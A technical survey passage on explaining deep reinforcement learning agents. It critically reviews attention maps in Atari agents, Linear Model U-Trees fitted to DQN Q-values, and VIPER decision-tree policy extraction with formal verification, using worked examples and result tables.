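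This may also help to explain why Huber and colleagues found that every method except Puri and colleagues' regularly highlighted the score in Amidar. The score is a good indicator of how a game is going, so it can affect the estimated value of a state without favouring any particular move.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers covered the frame. When they used random noise instead of black, both methods did worse than random maps in Ms. Pac-Man, on both the Q-value and the advantage. Occlusion with grey patches and Puri and colleagues' method with blurring did much better when the frame was covered with noise, but lost most of their lead when it was covered with black. Each map seems to show how the network responds to one particular kind of change to the frame.

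Huber and colleagues did not test attention maps, but DARQN's design partly determines what the result would be. DARQN computes its attention weights before the output layer, so randomising that layer while keeping the frame and memory the same would make the Q-values meaningless but leave the attention map unchanged. This does not apply to the i-DQN, whose attention over stored keys is itself the output layer.

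### Attention in game-playing agents

In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) report the closest direct test of attention in an Atari agent. Their agent has separate branches for choosing an action and for estimating the value of the state. Each branch computes a mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for each cell of the feature grid, and multiplies the features by it. To test the action mask in a trained agent, they replaced it with 1 − M, swapping the bright and dark areas. The table shows average scores over 100 games, using the best of five training runs for each design.

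| Game | Trained without masks | Trained with masks | Action mask inverted | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 662 | 640 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,573 | 5,314 | 194 | 248 |
| Space Invaders | 18,532 | 19,213 | 420 | 142 |
| Beam Rider | 28,341 | 27,671 | 2,064 | 357 |
| Fishing Derby | 32.1 | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 2,728 | 6,702 | 281 | 83 |

Inverting the mask ruined the agent's play in all six games. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the mask marks areas that are useful for choosing actions. The result shows that the mask affects the agent's actions, but inversion is too drastic a change to show that the map is informative. If a mask were 0.9 everywhere, its map would highlight no area, yet inverting it would divide every feature by nine. The later layers, which would never have received such small numbers, might well fail too. Shuffling the mask's values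 between cells would be a fairer test because it would keep their overall size the same.

The first two columns provide a better comparison. An agent without masks is equivalent to one with a mask of 1 everywhere, so training it amounts to the equal-weights test Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed. The masks more than doubled the score in Seaquest, where only the agent with both masks learned to refill its oxygen, and raised it by about 16 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. In the other four games the difference was small, so the agent did not need a learned mask to play them well.

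Itaya and colleagues also changed what the agent saw. As its submarine rose for air in Seaquest, they pasted a full oxygen gauge over the nearly empty one. The submarine kept rising for two of the frames shown, then dived. Only the picture had changed, so the full gauge must have caused the dive, yet the action mask no longer highlighted the gauge once it looked full. This is a single example, but it shows why an object with a low weight in the current frame can still be relevant, because the loss of attention to the gauge can itself change the action.

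This agent is not a Q-network. For Q-networks that choose their moves through attention over the screen, there seems to be no published test that changes the game systematically, trains a rival set of attention weights or randomises the layers, although one may exist in work that is hard to find. Maruyama and colleagues tested their maps by deleting parts of the image, but the attention branch they added to their DQN does not influence its moves. In related work, *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a Q-learning agent guided by human attention maps with one guided by inverted maps. The maps come from a separate network, so the comparison concerns their value for training. *CAMAL* (2026) trains attention with outlines of the relevant objects and checks it by removing and inserting pixels. Its maps did better on this check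 than those of an earlier method, and it notes that recent work on supervising attention had not included such checks.

*Action Q-Transformer*, from the same laboratory as the inverted masks, would be a good candidate for a proper test. It is a Q-network trained with Rainbow's algorithm that produces a separate attention map for each action. In Breakout, the map for "right" covers the area to the right of the paddle and the map for "left" covers the area to the left, from which the researchers infer that the agent has learned where each action will take the paddle. They support this with selected frames from their highest-scoring model. Moving the paddle and ball independently in ToyBox could show whether the maps follow. The unmodified game also provides a control, because "fire" and "no action" have the same effect once the ball is in play. If the maps for these two actions differed substantially,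 the difference could not reflect anything the actions do, but the paper does not report this comparison.

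## Linear Model U-Trees: fitting a tree to the Q-values

An attention map can mark the ball and the paddle, but it doesn't show how their positions determine the Q-values. A decision tree fitted to the Q-values provides rules for this. Liu and colleagues introduced the Linear Model U-Tree (LMUT) in 2018 and believed it was the first readable surrogate for a deep network's Q-values. In their experiments on one game, however, the tree that matched the Q-values best played clearly worse than a tree with four times the error.

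### A linear formula in each leaf

The U-tree, a method from the 1990s, learns Q-values by growing a tree, without a neural network. A later version handles continuous features such as speed and stores a constant in each leaf. A Linear Model U-Tree (LMUT) instead stores a linear formula in each leaf and learns from the Q-values of a trained DQN.

Each action has its own tree. A state with features x₁, x₂, … passes down the tree to one leaf, which predicts

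Q(s,a) ≈ w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

The surrogate chooses a move by computing this prediction for every action and taking the highest.

In the paddle game used earlier to explain CART, the Q-values for moving left were 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1 as d, the ball's position relative to the paddle, went from −3 to 3. Splitting at d < 0 and predicting a constant in each leaf left a squared error of 4. With linear leaves, the same split fits all six values exactly, using 6 − d in the left leaf and 4 − d in the right leaf. Even a single line with no split leaves an error of about 0.86. A linear tree therefore usually needs fewer leaves, and Liu and colleagues expected smaller trees to be easier to interpret, although each linear leaf takes more work to read than a constant.

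### Recorded history or fresh play

Liu and colleagues collected training data for the tree in two ways. In Experience Training, they recorded every state and action while the DQN was learning, then used the finished DQN to compute a Q-value for each recorded pair. In Active Play, the finished DQN played new games while the tree learned. Its moves were random at first, and the chance of a random move gradually fell to zero. Active Play doesn't need the training record, which takes up a lot of memory and may not be available to someone who has only the finished network.

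The Q-values come from the finished network in both cases, so the recorded history doesn't contain outdated estimates. The states differ because much of the recorded history comes from games played before the network had learned to play well, which include many situations that the finished DQN would rarely get into.

Another weakness of both methods is that each transition includes the Q-value of only the action the agent took, so the tree for "left" learns only from states in which the agent went left. Once random moves become rare, these are mostly states where left was the best choice. But to choose well, the surrogate also needs accurate Q-values for left in states where right is better. The DQN computes all its Q-values in one pass, so storing the others would have added very little overhead.

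Sun, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Cracking the Black Box*, fitted linear model trees to networks that estimate the chance of scoring the next goal in ice hockey and soccer. Professionals seldom shoot from the middle of the rink, so a tree fitted only to recorded play has little chance to learn that distance matters. The researchers therefore took recorded situations, replaced the player's action with another, and computed the network's Q-value for each new pair of situation and action.

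### Growing the tree

LMUT processes transitions in batches:

1. It sends each transition down the tree for its action and stores it in the leaf it reaches.
2. In every leaf, it adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce ½ Σ (Q̂ − Q)², where Q̂ is the DQN's value and Q is the leaf's prediction.
3. If this brings too little improvement, it tries splitting the leaf on each feature and looks for the split that most reduces the variance of the Q-values.
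4. If the best split reduces the variance enough, it creates the new leaves, which start with their parent's weights and then adjust them to their own transitions.

Each leaf can split only once per batch. For a single transition, the weight update in step 2 is

wⱼ ← wⱼ + α (Q̂ − Q) xⱼ

Suppose a leaf has the formula 5 − d, the step size α is 0.1, and a new state has d = −2 and a target of 8. The leaf predicts 7, which is 1 too low. The update raises the constant to 5.1 and changes the slope from −1 to −1.2, so the prediction becomes 7.5.

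The paper's pseudocode appears to have two mistakes. It adds the gradient of the error instead of subtracting it, which would make the fit worse. It also splits a leaf when the error is below a threshold, but according to the text, a leaf should be split when gradient descent has improved the fit too little.

The variance rule is fast, but it ignores the linear formulas. Suppose the Q-values for staying still are 7, 8, 9, 9, 8 and 7 at the same six positions, since staying still is best when the ball is overhead. Two lines that meet in the middle would fit perfectly. But splitting at d < 0 gives two groups with the same mean and variance as the whole. Because this split doesn't reduce the variance, the rule would cut off one of the outermost states instead. Liu and colleagues also tried a rule based on the linear fit, but earlier work had found that it produced trees that were harder to understand.

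### Measuring the influence of a feature

To summarise a large tree, Liu and colleagues give each feature an influence score. At a node N that splits on feature f, the score is

Inf(f,N) = (1 + w_f² / Σⱼ wⱼ²) × (var_N − Σ_c (n_c/n) var_c)

The first factor raises the score if feature f has a large weight in the node's linear formula. The second factor is the reduction in variance, where n_c of the node's n Q-values go to child c. The total influence of f is the sum of the scores of all the nodes that split on it.

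Suppose the Q-values at a node have a variance of 100, and the weighted average variance in its children is 24. The splitting feature has a weight of 3 and the only other feature has a weight of 1, so the splitting feature accounts for 9/10 of the total squared weight. Its influence at this node is (1 + 9/10) × (100 − 24) = 144.4.

This score depends on the units. If the splitting feature is a distance, converting it from metres to decimetres makes its values ten times as large and reduces its weight to 0.3. Its share of the squared weight drops to about 0.08 and its influence to about 82.3, although every prediction stays the same. The first factor is always between 1 and 2, so the units can't change a node's score by more than a factor of two. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training would remove this dependence.

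A more serious limitation is that the total includes only nodes that split on the feature. In the paddle example, a single line with no split fits the six values almost perfectly, so the ball's position would have an influence of zero even though it determines every prediction. A feature that raises all the Q-values equally can also score highly, as with perturbation saliency.

In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's velocity had an influence of 377 and its position 171. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The pole's angle had an influence of 30,542, followed by the cart's velocity (8,088), the cart's position (7,172) and the velocity of the pole's tip (2,954). Liu and colleagues note that these rankings match the common understanding of the two tasks.

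Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*, found nearly the opposite rankings. In Cart Pole, the pole's angle ranked last on two measures applied to their trees and a third applied directly to their DQN. In Mountain Car, position ranked above velocity on all three. The two teams used different DQNs and different measures, so each ranking could be right for its own network. But a sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that a surrogate is faithful.

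### Errors, leaf counts and rewards

Liu and colleagues compared LMUT with CART and with M5, an older method that can put either a constant or a linear formula in each leaf. CART and M5 need all their data at once, so the researchers trained them only on the recorded history. They also tested FIMT, which updates a linear model tree after every transition.

In the third game, Flappy Bird, a bird must fly between pipes. The state is four black-and-white images of 80 × 80 pixels. For Active Play, LMUT trained on 30,000 transitions, and the researchers measured its error on another 10,000. Each surrogate then played 100 games. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the average number of leaves and the average reward, in that order.

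| Surrogate and data | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART, recorded | 0.548 / 1,772 / −157.19 | 34.4 / 55,531 / 100.52 | 0.036 / 700 / 79.13 |
| M5, constant leaves, recorded | 0.366 / 780 / −200.00 | 48.8 / 615 / 65.59 | 0.041 / 226 / 42.14 |
| M5, linear leaves, recorded | 0.236 / 240 / −178.72 | 37.2 / 155 / 49.99 | 0.030 / 413 / 78.26 |
| FIMT, recorded | 5.182 / 4,012 / −190.41 | 66.0 / 6,626 / 42.88 | too slow to run |
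| LMUT, recorded | 0.944 / 621 / −154.57 | 27.4 / 658 / 145.80 | 0.043 / 579 / 97.62 |
| LMUT, fresh play | 1.015 / 453 / −149.91 | 43.8 / 416 / 147.91 | 0.050 / 229 / 103.32 |
| DQN | reward −126.43 | reward 175.52 | reward 123.42 |

LMUT earned the highest reward of any surrogate in all three games, though it never equalled the DQN. It had the lowest error on the recorded data only in Cart Pole. In Mountain Car, the M5 tree with linear leaves had fewer than half as many leaves as LMUT and an RMSE of 0.236, compared with LMUT's 0.944. But it scored −178.72 against LMUT's −154.57, which means it took about 24 more steps per game, since a player loses a point for each step. The M5 tree with constant leaves also had a lower error than LMUT, but it scored −200, which means it never reached the goal in 100 games.

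### Why a closer fit can play worse

One reason is that a small error can reverse the choice of action, while a larger error shared by all the actions does not affect it, as in the earlier two-action example. In Mountain Car, a push that wastes one step lowers the return by at most 1, while the Q-values in Liu and colleagues' examples are around −30. An error of 0.37 is about 1 per cent of that, but it can easily change which of two similar actions looks better.

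Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had this problem with their own trees. When they selected trees by regression error alone, the errors were very small but the rewards were low, because the best actions' Q-values were close together in some crucial states. They added a second score that compares the tree's ranking of the actions with the DQN's. The resulting trees, which split on weighted sums of two features, needed only 45 leaves in Cart Pole and scored the maximum of 200. Their DQN scored 194.85, so the trees played better than the network but were inaccurate copies of it, because they did not reproduce its occasional failures.

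The hockey trees were similarly better at predicting values than differences. Using one of their splitting rules, Sun and colleagues predicted the Q-values of shots with an RMSE of 0.012, compared with 0.139 for a null model. When they fitted trees to a shot's impact, which is the change in Q-value from the previous event, the error was 0.0163, barely below the null model's 0.0176.

Liu and colleagues give another explanation, based on which states the trees fit best. Early in training the DQN makes many poor moves, and CART and M5 give these early transitions as much weight as any others. LMUT processes the history in order, so it fits the later, better play more closely. The researchers noticed that the CART and M5 trees tended to choose badly in key situations, such as when the pole was tilting fast to one side. They suggest that FIMT has the opposite problem because it adapts only to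 its latest data.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately from other explanations. Shuffling the recorded transitions before training LMUT would have shown whether their order matters. The team could also have trained M5 on 30,000 saved transitions of fresh play. Without these tests, LMUT's advantage over M5 might come from the order of the data, the way it fits its leaves, or both.

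A surrogate's own mistakes can also take it into unfamiliar states. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a bound for surrogates that copy actions. If the surrogate errs in a fraction ε of the states the network visits, and each wrong action loses at most 1 point, the surrogate can score up to T²ε points less than the network over T steps. With 200 steps and one error in a thousand, that is 40 points. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, it would be only 0.2. The 40-point loss is a worst case, but it shows how a surrogate can match the network in nearly all the states the network visits and still play badly. One remedy is to give more weight to states where mistakes do more harm.

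### A test with other networks

Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, found much larger gaps between LMUT and the DQN. For each of three games, they trained two DQNs to about the same score, then measured how much random noise they could add to the Q-values before play got worse. They called the DQN that withstood more noise the more robust one. The third game was Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed chain up to a target height. The ranges in the table cover trees with and without two kinds of pruning.

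| Game and DQN | DQN's score | Trees' median error | Trees' score | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, less robust | 500 | 1.13 to 3.30 | 15 to 19 | 21 |
| Cart Pole, more robust | 500 | 1.31 to 1.60 | 54 to 75 | 21 |
| Mountain Car, less robust | −146.5 | 131 to 158 | −200 | −200 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | −141.3 | 462 to 497 | −156 to −153 | −200 |
| Acrobot, less robust | −78 | 25.3 to 25.9 | −397 to −306 | −500 |
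| Acrobot, more robust | −75 | 20.7 to 22.0 | −352 to −247 | −500 |

In Cart Pole, the trees fitted to the less robust DQN played no better than chance, although the DQN itself had a perfect score. Green and Sheppard suggest that the trees led the game into states where the DQN had not learned to play robustly. They propose training the DQN further on the states the tree reaches, then fitting a new tree.

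In Mountain Car, the trees with the lower errors again played worse, but this comparison is less informative because the trees copied two different DQNs, whose Q-values may be on different scales. With one point lost per step and a discount factor of 0.99, no true return can be below −100. A median error of 131 or more therefore means that the DQN's Q-values, the trees' predictions or both were outside the possible range. The robustness measure also depends on scale. Doubling all of a network's Q-values would not change any of its moves, but the network could then withstand twice as much noise.

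Green and Sheppard also started each new leaf with small random weights, because performance was very poor when new leaves inherited their parent's weights, as in Liu and colleagues' algorithm. Green and Sheppard's results are therefore not an exact replication, but they do show that LMUT's good scores don't extend to every DQN.

After training, Green and Sheppard pruned branches that predicted new data less accurately than the node above them. For the less robust Cart Pole DQN, this cut the average number of leaves from 121 to 64 and the median error from 3.30 to 1.20. Nearly half the leaves had made the predictions worse, so reading them as rules would have been a poor guide to what the DQN computes. The pruned trees played no better, scoring 17 compared with 19 before pruning.

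### Reading one rule

Liu and colleagues illustrate the trees with a few extracted rules. Each rule gives a range for every feature and the average Q-value of each action within those ranges. One rule for Mountain Car covers states in which the car is moving very slowly towards the left-hand hill. Pushing right has the highest average Q-value in these states, −29.4. They explain that the car has almost stopped, so pushing right will start to build up speed in that direction. Another rule covers states in which the car is climbing the left-hand hill faster. Pushing left has the highest average Q-value in these states, −25.2, because a higher starting point will help the car on its final run to the right.

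These rules are easy to follow and make physical sense. But the tree contains only the ranges and the numbers, and the explanation about stored energy is the researchers' interpretation. The averages also simplify the surrogate, which uses the linear formulas to choose its moves, so if pushing right is better on average in some range, pushing left could still be better at one end of it. Because each action has its own tree, a rule comparing three actions combines a leaf from each tree and applies only where all three leaves overlap.

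Mountain Car also has only two features, position and velocity, so anyone with access to the DQN can compute its action at every point on a grid and colour a chart by action. The chart would show the network's behaviour without a surrogate's errors. A tree is more useful when there are too many features to plot, but then it also tends to be harder to read.

### Splitting on single pixels

In Flappy Bird, each of the tree's tests checks whether a particular pixel is white. To explain a decision, Liu and colleagues follow the path from the top of the tree to the leaf and mark the pixels tested along the way that have above-average influence (over 0.008). Most of the tests use the same one of the four frames, which they identify as the most recent. They infer that this frame shows where the bird and the pipes are, while the other three give further information about the bird's position and velocity.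 Over the whole tree, the most influential pixels are in the upper left, where the bird usually flies.

The marked pixels are partly arbitrary. When the bird covers one pixel, it usually covers the neighbouring ones too, so several tests would split the states almost equally well, and a small change in the data could change which one is chosen. A pixel that never changes can't reduce the variance, so the marks always fall where things move. The tree also can't express a general relation such as "the bird is below the gap". It needs separate tests for different heights, while a DQN's convolutional filters apply the same pattern everywhere on the screen.

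The path is also only part of the calculation, because the leaf then applies a linear formula to all the pixels. Liu and colleagues count 6,400 features for this game, so each leaf has 6,401 weights. The 229 leaves of the tree trained on fresh play would hold about 1.47 million weights, more than twice as many as the 2013 DQN. A reader can check the few pixels that led to a leaf, but the leaf's formula is no easier to understand than a layer of a neural network.

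### Trees with hundreds of leaves

A large tree is hard to understand as a whole, even when its features are few and meaningful. Saulières describes a linear model tree as interpretable "to the extent of the size of the tree". In Mountain Car, the tree trained on fresh play has 453 leaves, each with two slopes and a constant, for a total of 1,359 numbers, plus the thresholds that lead to each leaf.

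*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) describes a similar case. The agent, which is not a DQN, steers a ship into dock with five controls, and its surrogate has 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15. According to the paper, the whole tree is too large for anyone to work through, but parts of it are readable. A tree of this size can still provide local explanations, because for any single state a person follows at most 15 tests to a leaf and can see how each feature enters the formulas for the five controls. According to the companion paper, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022), the surrogate is not an optimal fit but performs nearly as well as the agent and is fast enough to run alongside it.

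Two of the four LMUT researchers, Liu and Schulte, later worked on making the trees smaller. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue that trees built on raw pixels are too large to yield understandable rules. They train a separate network to split each frame into objects and describe each object with a few numbers, such as the vertical distance between the bird and a pipe. They then search for a tree that balances accuracy against size.

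They also changed the target from the Q-value to the action's advantage over the state's value. The tree no longer has to reproduce changes in value that affect all actions equally, so its splits relate more directly to the choice of action.

In Flappy Bird, their tree had 62 leaves, while a CART tree on raw pixels needed 1,007 to explain about the same amount of variance. They did not report how well the new trees played, so it is unclear whether the smaller size reduced reward. In their survey, only 4 of 12 reinforcement-learning practitioners could tell what the highlighted pixels of the older trees represented, while all 12 recognised what the new features meant. However, these features come from another neural network, and Liu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not have a clear meaning in every game.

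## VIPER: fitting a tree to the network's actions

Liu and colleagues fitted their trees to a DQN's Q-values, and some of the trees with the smallest errors played badly. Another approach is to copy the network's actions, since only the actions affect the game. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with an algorithm called VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction). VIPER trains a decision tree partly on states that the tree itself reaches, and it gives more weight to states where a mistake would lose more reward. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could prove safe, so their experiments also help to show whether a proof about a tree holds for the network it copies.

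### Why copying recorded games fails

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the network's games and trains a tree to predict the network's action in each state. The recordings contain only states that the network reaches, so they include few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a simple controller learned from recordings of the laps. Adding more laps didn't stop the kart from falling off under the controller, because most of the laps were very similar. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing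 from the recordings.

The previous section gave the worst-case loss from such mistakes, T²ε. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability ε. When it has to rely on its own previous output, the expected number of mistakes over T items can be

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε

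With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this is about 17.7 mistakes.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), first trains an imitator on games the expert plays. The imitator then plays, and the expert labels each state the imitator reaches with the action the expert would have taken. A new imitator learns from all the states collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. Labelling takes a person a lot of time, but a DQN can label any state in a single pass.

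DAgger also has a better guarantee. Suppose the imitator errs in a fraction ε of the states it reaches itself, and a single mistake reduces the total reward by at most u if the expert takes over afterwards. The total loss is then at most uTε, which is 0.2 points in the example if u is 1. But in Cart Pole, one wrong push can make the pole fall and lose all the remaining reward, so u can be almost as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than T²ε.

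The labels may also be poor. If a tree reaches states where the DQN plays badly, as Green and Sheppard suspected theirs did, it will copy the DQN's weaknesses there.

### The VIPER algorithm

DAgger treats all wrong actions alike, but a DQN's Q-values show which ones would be expensive. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

where V(s) is the Q-value of the network's chosen action and the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is the most that one wrong action could cost, according to the network's estimates.

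The algorithm works as follows:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER stores each state with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the stored states, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. CART grows a tree on this set, using the network's actions as labels.
4. The new tree plays several games. The network labels every state the tree reaches, and VIPER adds these states to the store.
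5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and VIPER keeps the tree that does best in a final test.

Suppose each state has two actions. A state where their Q-values are 10 and 9.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one where they are 10 and 0 gets a weight of 10, so VIPER selects the second state 100 times as often. With 990 states of the first kind and 10 of the second, a tree that is wrong only in the 10 critical states agrees with the network 99 per cent of the time. But the critical states make up about half of VIPER's training set, so the same tree would be right only about half the time there.

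When a network outputs action probabilities and has no Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

### A policy that agrees more and earns less

Bastani and colleagues built a small decision problem to show that agreement with the oracle can be a poor guide to reward. With example numbers, it is a corridor with positions from −9 to 9. The player starts at 0 and has 30 steps. Reaching position 9 gives 29.5 points, reaching −9 gives none, and either ends the game. At position −8, the player can also move down to get 30 points. The oracle therefore walks left to −8 and goes down.

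"Always left" and "always right" are both policies too simple to do this. "Always left" makes ten moves, including the forced exit at the end of the corridor, and agrees with the oracle on nine of them, but it walks past the prize and earns nothing. "Always right" earns 29.5, even though it agrees with the oracle only on the forced exit.

The reward a policy loses equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over the states it visits, where a is the action it takes. "Always left" makes only one mistake, at −8, and loses 30 there. "Always right" makes nine mistakes, but it loses nothing on the first eight because the oracle could still turn back and reach the prize. It loses 0.5 on the ninth, when it steps from 8 to 9.

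However, VIPER would give these mistakes the same weight. The problem has three actions, and moving down anywhere except −8 ends the game with no reward. The lowest Q-value is therefore 0 at every position between the two ends, so each has a weight of 30. "Always left" is wrong at one of these positions and "always right" at nine, so "always left" still has the lower weighted error. A tree with one split could avoid the problem by choosing down at positions below −7.5 and left everywhere else, so the flaw matters mainly when a tree is too small to copy every action.

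A single very bad action makes the weight large even if the other two are equally good. With Q-values of 10, 10 and 0, the weight is 10, but choosing the second action instead of the first loses no value. With only two actions, the weight is exactly the value lost by choosing the worse one.

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) replaces the weight with the gap between the network's two highest action scores, because its network has no Q-values. That rule would give 10, 10 and 0 a weight of 0, but it would also give 10, 9.9 and 0 a weight of only 0.1, so the training set would rarely include states where the third action is disastrous.

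### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for the general method behind VIPER. With high probability, at least one of the policies from N rounds satisfies

reward of the policy ≥ reward of the oracle − Tε − c

where c hardly grows with T. Here ε is the lowest average weighted error that any policy of the allowed kind could achieve on the states from all the rounds. The DAgger bound charges every mistake the maximum cost u, while this one charges each mistake the weight of its state. The loss therefore stays small if the policy makes few mistakes in critical states.

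The bound doesn't strictly cover trees grown by CART. The proof requires a learner whose error is a convex function of its parameters, which lets each round's training do nearly as well as the best policy for all the data so far. A tree's error is not convex, because moving a threshold has no effect until it passes a data point, when the error jumps. CART also chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier ones, so it can miss the best tree. Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

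The theorem also requires an impractical number of rounds, which grows with the square of the largest weight times the square of T. With a largest weight of 10 and T = 200 steps, this product is 4 million, while the Pong experiment below used 80 rounds. The theorem assumes that the oracle's true Q-values are known, but a DQN only estimates them. The evidence for VIPER's trees is therefore mostly experimental.

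### Atari Pong and the gap between pixels and symbols

The main experiment started from a DQN that plays Atari Pong from the screen and earns the maximum reward of 21. The tree learns to predict the DQN's actions from a symbolic state instead of the image. This state includes the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's paddle. The paper calls the state seven-dimensional but lists eight quantities.

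VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also scored 21. Bastani and colleagues then grew trees of different depths with VIPER and with DAgger, which gives every mistake the same weight. The table shows the number of nodes in the smallest tree that reached each reward.

| Reward | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The weighting probably accounts for most of the difference. These trees may not be the smallest possible. *SPOT* (2025) notes that optimising a tree directly for reward can work better than imitating a complex policy.

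The tree's perfect score shows that a player can win using these eight numbers, but not that the DQN uses them. For example, the symbolic state leaves out the opponent's paddle, while the DQN receives the whole screen. If the opponent's position changes and the eight numbers stay the same, the tree has to choose the same action, but the DQN may choose differently. The tree therefore can't show whether the DQN relies on the opponent's position. Bastani and colleagues also don't report how often the tree and the DQN chose the same action.

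They consider the symbolic state a reasonable limitation for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of how symbolic states change over time anyway. The limitation is more serious when explaining a network that works from pixels. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes VIPER as limited to low-dimensional settings. Saulières mentions a later tree that uses the positions of sprites, the small pictures that make up a game's screen, along with the sprites themselves. This input is closer to the image, but still not exactly what the network receives.

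VIPER can lose a lot of reward even when the input is symbolic. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER's trees matched a PPO network in Cart Pole but scored only 164 in LunarLander, compared with the network's 283. In DoorKey, the trees scored 0.55 and the network scored 0.97.

### Checking a tree's robustness

Bastani and colleagues call a policy robust at a state if small changes to the state's numbers don't alter the action the policy chooses. For a tree, a program can compute exactly how large those changes can be before the action changes. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states, so the program measures the distance from the state to the nearest point of each region with a different action and takes the shortest.

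Suppose a state has d = 2 and v = 1, and two leaves hold a different action from the one the tree chooses there. The first leaf requires d ≤ −1, so d must change by 3. The second requires d ≤ 1 and v ≥ 3, so d must change by 1 and v by 2. The distance to a leaf is the largest change needed in any one number, so the first leaf is at distance 3 and the second at distance 2. The tree's action therefore can't change as long as both numbers change by less than 2.

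For the 769-node Pong tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five randomly chosen states, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. The DAgger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state. The distance applies equally to positions, velocities and accelerations, so its value depends on their units.

The researchers compared these times with Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also located the distance only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. But the researchers ran Reluplex on a separate network that they had trained on the symbolic state, not on the DQN. The comparison therefore shows that trees are easier to check than networks of this kind, but provides no information about the DQN's robustness. *VESPA* (2026) cites several later methods for verifying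 neural policies directly, so the difference in speed may be smaller now.

### A fault that the network did not share

To prove that a tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues needed exact rules for the game's motion, which they didn't have for Atari Pong. They wrote a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player's paddle moves along the bottom of the screen. A neural network (again not a DQN) learned to play it perfectly, and VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that also earned the maximum reward of 250.

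The proof must show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If this holds, the ball will keep returning and the player will never lose. The limit is 40 steps because the screen is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step. Both the tree and the ball's motion follow linear rules within separate regions, so the claim can be written as a combination of linear inequalities. A program called Z3 then searches for a starting state that violates the claim.

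Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. This fault had not appeared in ordinary test games, where the tree scored perfectly. The original network did not fail from that starting state, although the researchers point out that it may have other, unknown faults.

They found two ways to fix the problem without changing the network. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other was to lengthen the paddle by one unit. With either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

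A proof about a surrogate therefore applies only to the surrogate. This is enough if the tree replaces the network in use, as the researchers intended. Extending the proof to the network would require showing that the two choose the same action in every state the proof covers. That would mean verifying the network, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. A fault in the tree is easier to check for in the network, because anyone can run the network from the same state and see whether it fails too.

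The separation is even clearer in their work on Cart Pole. A tree with a single test earned the maximum reward, but a high reward requires only that the pole stay above a certain height. The researchers also wanted stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the goal from any nearby state. Neither the tree nor its neural network was stable. They therefore trained a new tree to copy a controller calculated from the equations of motion instead of the neural network, and proved that this tree was stable under a close approximation of those equations.

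### The policy-improvement criterion

Li and colleagues changed what the tree minimises. VIPER's trees learn only whether an action is right or wrong, with a weight for the state. Their method, Dpic, gives each action its own cost:

cost(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a)

This loss is the action's advantage with the sign reversed. With Q-values of 10, 10 and 0, the losses are 0, 0 and 10, so the tree can choose either good action without a penalty.

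The costs also determine the splits. If the same action has the lowest cost in a group and in both parts after a split, the split does not reduce the total cost, so many splits may look equally useless. Li and colleagues therefore use an entropy-based measure, which favours splits that concentrate the cost on fewer actions.

Dpic sums costs over states from the network's games, but the reward a tree loses depends on the states the tree reaches. In the corridor, the oracle visits only positions 0 to −8. "Always right" has no cost at these positions, so it would get a perfect score under Dpic, although it later loses 0.5 points at position 8. For small trees, Li and colleagues add a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the network, which helps keep the tree near the network's usual states.

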